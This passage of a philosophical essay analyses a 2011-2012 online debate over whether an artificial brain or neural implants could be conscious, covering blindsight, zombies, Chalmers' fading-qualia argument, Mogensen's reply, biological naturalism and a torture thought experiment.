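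If pain and the brain state are the same thing, we don't have to explain why we need both, and pain has effects because the brain state does. This position is attractive, but Weinberg was right that Resch had not shown it to be true. Resch's evidence was that cochlear and retinal implants restore hearing and sight. Weinberg replied that a part you use to hear is different from a part you use to be yourself, and Resch said the only difference he could see was that nobody had replaced the second kind yet. The implants show that artificial parts can supply signals to a conscious brain, but not that a conscious brain could be made entirely of them.

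But our talk about pain is also a problem for Weinberg. An artificial brain with the right organisation would complain of pain for the same functional reasons we do. If it could do so without feeling anything, he needs to explain how our own complaints depend on feeling pain.

Resch also tried to explain why experience seems so mysterious. Each region of the brain shares its results with the others but not how it reached them, so the region that produces speech can report that two faces differ, or that one note is higher than another, without being able to say how. Weinberg accepted that this might explain why we can't describe one human quale in terms of another, but not why there are qualia at all. This objection seems right, because Resch gives a good explanation of why we would be puzzled by experience if we had it, but doesn't explain why we have it.

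### Two readings of blindsight

Resch wrote on 18 September that without qualia you would be "blind and dysfunctional". Weinberg replied that blindsight proves this false. He argued that if people can respond to things they report not seeing, information can be useful to a person who has no experience of it.

Resch took blindsight as evidence that the mind is modular. Visual processing goes on, but its results don't reach the regions that would let the person report seeing. Weinberg objected that people with blindsight have nothing wrong with their speech. Resch agreed, but said the speech region is blind because the visual data never reaches it. He compared this to two people sitting side by side, one with eyes open and one with eyes closed. If you ask only the one whose eyes are closed, you learn nothing about what the other sees.

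Weinberg answered that the person with closed eyes can still guess how many fingers you are holding up. Resch then described an indirect route through the brain, in which the right side sees the scene and can pass the number three to the left side, but not the picture. The person would guess correctly and truthfully deny seeing anything. This is only an analogy, since blindsight usually follows damage to the primary visual cortex, not a break between the two halves of the brain, but it shows how a correct guess could depend on an experience that the speaker can't report.

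By then Weinberg had narrowed his claim. On 19 September he wrote that he didn't deny there might be sub-personal qualia in blindsight, only that the person has any. With that concession, blindsight no longer shows that the brain can use information without any experience, though it does suggest that information can guide what a person does without giving that person a visual experience. Resch replied that merely knowing the number is a faint kind of quale. That is possible, but if every useful response counts as some kind of experience, or as a sign of experience hidden elsewhere in the brain, it is hard to see what could count against his view.

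Blindsight does not refute the equal-information argument, however. The brain of someone with blindsight is organised differently from a normal one, so a functionalist would expect the experience to differ too. A counterexample would need two brains with the same organisation and different experiences.

### A brain formed by chance

Resch and Weinberg came closest to discussing such a case when Resch raised the example of a duplicate brain. Weinberg had written that a pinch feels as it does partly because our neurons have qualia of their own, and partly because of the "billions of lifetimes of different species and substances" that came before us. Resch accepted the point about neurons but thought the past lifetimes were irrelevant. He argued that if a random quantum fluctuation produced a duplicate of you, its brain would create the same experience.

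Weinberg asked why. He suggested that quantum events may be unrepeatable, and that being unrepeatable may be what makes something an event. This could mean that an exact duplicate will never occur, but that would not affect Resch's claim about what would happen if one did. To disagree with Resch, Weinberg has to say that the duplicate could match you in every physical respect and still have a different experience because it lacks your past. His remark about lifetimes suggests that he thought something like this, though he never quite said so.

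Resch replied that he thought identical brains have identical experiences, and that if they don't, we have little hope of understanding them. The second point is more a reason to hope he is right than evidence that he is. Weinberg pointed to studies of identical and conjoined twins, which he said show unexpected differences as well as similarities. But twins don't have identical brains, so the studies don't test Resch's claim.

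They had a similar disagreement about life. Resch claimed that a dead organism would live again if you put its parts back where they were. Weinberg objected that putting a candle's parts back together doesn't relight the wick. Resch answered that the flame would return if you also restored the velocities of the particles. He uses "organisation" to mean everything about a thing's present state, including how its parts are moving, and he thinks the past matters only through the traces it has left there. But the past also affects whether memories are true, since a duplicate of you would seem to remember a childhood it never had. Still, it is hard to see why false memories should feel any different, and Weinberg offered no reason.

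Someone can agree with Resch about the duplicate without accepting his claim about an artificial brain, because the duplicate is made of the same materials as the original. Resch tried to address this difference by imagining atoms whose nuclei contained no protons or neutrons but had the same mass and a positive charge. He argued that a brain built from them would behave like any other, and asked whether Weinberg agreed. It would be odd to deny that such a brain had experience just because of what was inside its nuclei. But the brain would still have cells and a metabolism, which a computer lacks.

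Seth thinks this difference may be decisive. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, above all to keep the body alive. Even single cells work to stay alive, continually rebuilding the material they are made of. Computers don't rebuild themselves, and simulating the process would not obviously help, since "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer".

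Seth's view resembles Weinberg's idea that a silicon organism could have experience if it grew by itself. But Seth doesn't treat experience as basic, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. He presents his view as plausible, not proven, and Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A functionalist could add that self-maintenance is something a system does, so a machine might one day do it.

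Seth's view also separates two questions that Weinberg tended to treat as one. Seth holds that reproducing the brain's mechanisms in fine enough detail would by definition produce consciousness, with a physically identical copy as the limiting case. So he would presumably agree with Resch about the chance duplicate, whose cells would be alive from the moment it formed, but doubt, as Weinberg does, that a conventional computer could be conscious.

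## Whether Weinberg's view implies zombies and whether it can be tested

Terren Suydam had expected Weinberg to call the simulated Craig a zombie, with no experience behind the "yummy noises" he makes over his simulated meal. Suydam thought Weinberg was entitled to say so, since it was just a way of saying no to the doctor.

Within a day, Weinberg told Resch that an artificial brain might look and act as we think a brain does, but would be "just a puppet running on recorded instructions" that fools us into imagining it is alive. He was describing a zombie, though he didn't call it one. The comparison isn't very good, because a puppet moves when somebody pulls a string and a recording plays the same way every time, whereas an artificial brain would have to respond to things its makers never foresaw.

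Resch asked on 18 September 2012 how Weinberg knew that Resch himself wasn't a zombie, and suggested that perhaps only conscious people could understand Weinberg's theory. Weinberg answered that sense is "self-translucent", by which he seems to have meant that conscious beings recognise one another directly. Resch replied that Weinberg would then recognise conscious computers when they arrived, and wouldn't treat them as second-class citizens. Weinberg dismissed this as a promise about the future. But his answer already had a problem, because we can't rely on recognising consciousness directly if a puppet can fool us.

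Other posts suggest that he didn't believe in perfect zombies. On 13 July 2011 he told Mazer that of course somebody could produce a thing that acts as if it were conscious, but in the same post he denied that anything very different from a neuron could do everything a neuron does. Weinberg (2012) likewise wrote in *Forget Zombies, Let's Talk Torture* on 2 October that someone with a largely artificial brain would not behave normally, because "there would be glitches that would be dead giveaways", and that these would get worse over time.

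So Weinberg accepts zombies that can fool an audience, at least for a while, but rejects zombies that work exactly as people do. He needs to reject the second kind because the best argument against him begins with a replacement that works.

### Replacing the visual cortex

Papaioannou made this argument in April 2012, in the thread that Weinberg had started about awareness and symmetry. He claimed on 8 April that if zombies are possible then so are zombie brain parts, and a surgeon could use one to make somebody partly a zombie. The next day he gave the visual cortex as his example. With a few details filled in, the argument runs as follows:

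1. Removing the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, makes a person blind.
2. Suppose surgeons replace it with a device that receives and sends the same signals as the lost tissue wherever they cut, but contributes nothing to experience.
3. The rest of the brain then receives what it would have received anyway, so it does what it would have done anyway.
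4. The patient will therefore catch a ball, admire a sunset and say that she sees perfectly well.
5. If her visual experience has gone, she is blind and neither she nor anyone else can tell.

She wouldn't be lying, because whatever normally happens in the rest of her brain when she judges that the sky is red would still happen. Papaioannou found this absurd and concluded that the device must preserve her sight. He also considered the reply that the patient's brain as a whole stays conscious despite the device. Surgeons could then keep replacing neurons until only one biological neuron was left. If a fully artificial brain has no experience, that one neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none.

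Meeker agreed that zombies are impossible but didn't like this way of proving it. He pointed out that quarks and electrons are presumably unconscious and still make up conscious people, so a part can contribute to experience without having any itself. Papaioannou accepted this, but his argument still works because it requires only a device that doesn't contribute to experience.

Papaioannou had argued more strongly on 8 April that if partial zombies are possible, any of us could be one, and then nobody could know even of himself that he was conscious. This goes too far, because a person could be wrong about whether she sees and still be right that she experiences something. But the visual cortex case doesn't need that conclusion. It is already a problem for Weinberg's view if a sane, attentive woman could be completely wrong about whether she sees anything.

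Weinberg joined this part of the thread on 17 April, answering Meeker rather than Papaioannou. He wrote that assembling atoms has no power to "summon awareness from the void", so the atoms must have some awareness already. Meeker asked whether he would be just as conscious if someone rearranged his atoms. Weinberg asked in return whether Meeker would be just as conscious if he were made of golf balls. Meeker said yes, as long as the arrangement was functionally equivalent. Weinberg said it couldn't be, because function depends on what you arrange as well as how you arrange it.

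He is probably right about golf balls, which can't release neurotransmitters or react within a few thousandths of a second. But the surgeons can use anything that sends the right signals across the cut. Mazer argued in 2011 that what happens inside a small region of the brain can affect the neighbouring region only through what crosses the boundary between them, so the replacement's other properties might not matter. He imagined a robot with a tank of water inside it and sensors that move its limbs according to how the water moves. If you replaced the tank with a good enough simulation, the limbs would move in the same way.

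Weinberg replied to Mazer that living things don't work like that, since bodies often reject transplanted tissue. This is a poor counterexample, because the immune system rejects a transplant by detecting molecules on the surface of the transplanted cells, which is the kind of influence Mazer said a replacement would have to match. Weinberg also wrote that he agreed with physical reductionism "as far as the physical side of things is concerned". If he does, whether a device can send the right signals is a question for physics and engineering. The brain's chemistry may make such a device extremely hard to build, but that practical obstacle would have nothing to do with experience being basic.

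Papaioannou put the objection to Weinberg in a slightly different form on 1 October 2012. If implants worked but had no experience, he wrote, the patient would go on acting normally while "internally and impotently noticing" the loss of his own experience. Weinberg answered that people who lose their minds don't watch it happen as detached observers, because as the brain fails, there is less and less of "you" left to notice. He gave dementia and extreme drunkenness as examples.

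This is a good answer, and Papaioannou shouldn't have put it that way. Noticing is something brains do, and the rest of the patient's brain is supposed to be doing exactly what it did before. But in the April version the patient notices nothing, and Weinberg's examples don't help him there, because in none of them does experience disappear while behaviour stays the same. Dementia and drink both change how people behave, and so does Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see but walk into furniture.

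### Fading qualia and Mogensen's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers had published a similar argument in the 1990s, and Mazer put it to Weinberg in July 2011. Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. If the resulting silicon brain has no experience, experience either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded gradually. Chalmers found it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end experience. But if experience faded, someone with half his neurons replaced might see a washed-out pink and sincerely describe a vivid red, although nothing was wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers thought this implausible too, and concluded that the silicon brain would have the same experience as the original.

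Chalmers claimed less than Papaioannou did. He thinks zombies are conceivable, and that the laws of our world happen to tie experience to organisation. Papaioannou concluded on 8 April that either zombies are impossible or consciousness is.

Weinberg told Mazer that replacing neurons with chips would be more like dementia, with different aspects of the self losing touch with one another as the brain tried to route around the chips. Mazer pointed out that the brain would have nothing to route around if the chips did what the neurons did. Weinberg's reply therefore rejected the thought experiment without answering it.

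Andreas Mogensen's reply to Chalmers, which doesn't require the chips to fail, assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it has a holistic structure, so that what each part contributes depends on the whole.

Vagueness explains how replacing neurons could end consciousness without a sudden jump. No single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men are clearly bald. Likewise, there need not be any neuron whose replacement ends consciousness. Vagueness alone doesn't deal with the man who sees pink and says red, because he seems to be clearly conscious and clearly wrong. Holism is meant to rule out his case. If experience depends on the activity as a whole, replacing neurons need not fade the colours a man experiences while leaving his mind otherwise clear. It could instead become less and less definite whether he has any experience at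 all. There would then be no stage at which someone is definitely conscious and badly mistaken about his experience.

The holism suits Weinberg, since he wrote on 1 October 2012 that a conscious whole is "other than" the sum of its parts. He also said something close to the point about vagueness. When Papaioannou asked whether a patient would be fine with twelve implants and start to act strangely with thirteen, Weinberg replied that nobody can detect dementia from the first plaque in the brain. The next day he compared the brain to New York, where people get used to a new building here and there, but the city fails if too much of it is lost.

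Vagueness is more awkward for someone who thinks that experience is basic, because it is hard to see how a basic ingredient of the world could be only partly present. Weinberg can use his levels to reply that the molecules always have some experience, and that the only thing that is vague is whether there is still a person who has experience.

So Weinberg could borrow most of Mogensen's answer, and would be better off doing so, because he would no longer need to predict glitches. But the answer only defends the possibility that a silicon brain lacks experience, by explaining how it could do so without anyone being absurdly mistaken along the way. It gives no reason to think that a silicon brain does lack experience.

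It also seems to work less well for the visual cortex than for the whole brain. People who lose their visual cortex to a stroke remain clearly conscious of sounds, smells and their own thoughts. A holist would have to explain why replacing the visual cortex with a working device should put the patient's whole consciousness in doubt when losing it to a stroke doesn't. If the device puts only her sight in doubt, she is still clearly conscious, but she may be wrong to say that she definitely sees.

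### The torture scenario

On 27 September 2012 Weinberg offered a thought experiment of his own. You are tied up in a basement, and your captors will make the torture worse until you become one of them. Your own side has given you a "Chalmers" device that reads the electromagnetic fields in the room, predicts what everyone will do and supplies you with the most convincing words, gestures and sobs. Weinberg asked what law would limit how good acting can be, so that beyond some point you would actually have to "love Big Brother" to seem as if you did.

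Papaioannou replied that the perfect actor might or might not believe his part. He said that acting replaces behaviour from the top down, whereas his own argument involves replacing parts of the brain from the bottom up. Meeker objected that an actor performs in a particular situation, but a functional copy has to behave the same way in every situation. Weinberg answered that his device had no such limit and could run forever. Meeker said that in that case acting is no different from being. Weinberg insisted that you could always choose to stop, and Meeker replied that there must then be some circumstance in which you would.

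John Mikes, another member, described a similar experience. He wrote that political police arrested him in 1944 on suspicion of belonging to the anti-Nazi underground, to which he did belong. He persuaded them that he was a more or less neutral student, and after three days they released him with instructions to inform on his friends, which he never did. He said he had never been an actor and attributed his performance to the pressure to survive.

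Mikes's captors couldn't read his loyalties from his behaviour, and Weinberg's scenario is a more extreme version of the same case. This counts against the view that outward behaviour settles what a person feels. It doesn't count much against Clark, because the captive is conscious and the captors are wrong only about what he feels. It doesn't count against functionalism at all, because the captive's fear and his plan to escape are still active inside him, so a functionalist wouldn't say that he loves Big Brother.

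Weinberg later described the device as a kind of conjoined twin brain that you can switch on and off. A functionalist will ask how this twin works out what a convert would say. If it just picks whatever calms the captors, it isn't organised like a convert, and functionalism gives no reason to think that it feels like one. But if it goes through everything a convert would think and want, a functionalist will say that there really is a convert there. Weinberg would deny this for the same reason that he would deny experience to the simulated Craig, so the scenario doesn't settle their disagreement.

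It also fits badly with Weinberg's claim five days later that computing devices are always recognizable as such. He had told Meeker that one has to accept the premise of a thought experiment or explain why it is unworkable. He could say he allowed a flawless device only for the sake of argument, but then he should allow Papaioannou a flawless implant on the same terms.

In the second half of the post, Weinberg compared brains with computers. He argued that a computer with a burnt-out motherboard can run again once the board is replaced, whereas a living thing that loses its power supply never runs again. Papaioannou answered that doctors already replace body parts that break down. Weinberg had found a real difference, but only in how easily things can be repaired. Brain cells start to die within minutes of losing oxygen, while a computer isn't damaged by being switched off.

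### Could anything prove Weinberg wrong?

Weinberg had suggested that human experience draws together experiences from the levels below and above the person. On 18 September 2012, Resch told him that this would remain only a hypothesis until somebody found evidence for it or showed that it explained something new. Weinberg agreed that it was only a hypothesis and said he didn't know what he was supposed to do with it. He said it explained old things, such as consciousness and the hard problem. Meeker told him to test it and see whether it makes an observable prediction that turns out to be false.

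Marchal doubted that Weinberg's hypothesis explained even what was already known, because a theory that assumes consciousness can't solve the hard problem. Taking something as basic can be justified, as it was with electric charge, but physicists could calculate how charged objects would behave. Weinberg's hypothesis doesn't let anyone calculate what a person will feel.

Weinberg did make a prediction twelve days later. Papaioannou had proposed testing a brain implant by switching it on and off without telling the patient or the researcher judging the patient's behaviour. Weinberg wanted a harder test. Doctors would transfer one hemisphere to a device, then the other, then both, and the patient would live for several months at each stage before getting the original brain back. They would repeat this several times, with sham transfers as a control, and the patient would then decide whether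 it was safe to agree to the replacement. Weinberg expected complete failure, with immediate coma, amnesia, psychosis or death.

This is the kind of prediction Meeker had asked for, and Weinberg deserves some credit for making it. He weakened it the next day by saying that patients with many implants might or might not act strangely, depending on who defines "strange". Papaioannou asked which physical law would stop the implants from working, and Weinberg said there wasn't one.

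The test would also leave the main question open. Suppose the patient did well and came back saying she had been conscious the whole time. Weinberg would have been wrong about what devices can do, but he could still say that the device had stored memories of experiences nobody had. If she fell into a coma, a functionalist would say the device wasn't a good enough copy.

Functionalism is no easier to test than Weinberg's view, since a perfect functional copy behaves the same way whether or not it has any experience. Papaioannou admitted on 8 April that no experiment could prove that something isn't a zombie. On 4 April he had also said it was possible, but not plausible, that the mechanism that happened to evolve brings consciousness with it when another mechanism for the same behaviour would not. Meeker expected engineers to produce intelligent behaviour and simply assume that they had produced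 experience. That may well happen, but their assumption wouldn't test whether the experience was there.

On 4 April Marchal told Weinberg that comp can be refuted and its denial can't. He thought that comp implies what the laws of physics must be, so we can test it by comparing those laws with what we observe. Weinberg answered that using computation to refute comp is like testing whether things are flat by driving a steamroller over them. That is a bad objection, since an observation can disagree with a prediction however anyone calculated it. But Marchal's test depends on his own argument from comp to physics, so a functionalist who doesn't accept that argument can't use the test.

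Functionalists can say that their view makes better sense of how we know our own minds. Weinberg could compare the patient with the artificial visual cortex to someone who receives forged letters. Genuine letters are still genuine even if a forger can copy them, and likewise her reports of what she saw before the operation were still true. This is coherent, but if such devices worked, you couldn't tell from your conviction that you see the sky whether you had already had the operation. Functionalists don't have this worry, because on their view someone with a perfect replacement really would see the sky.
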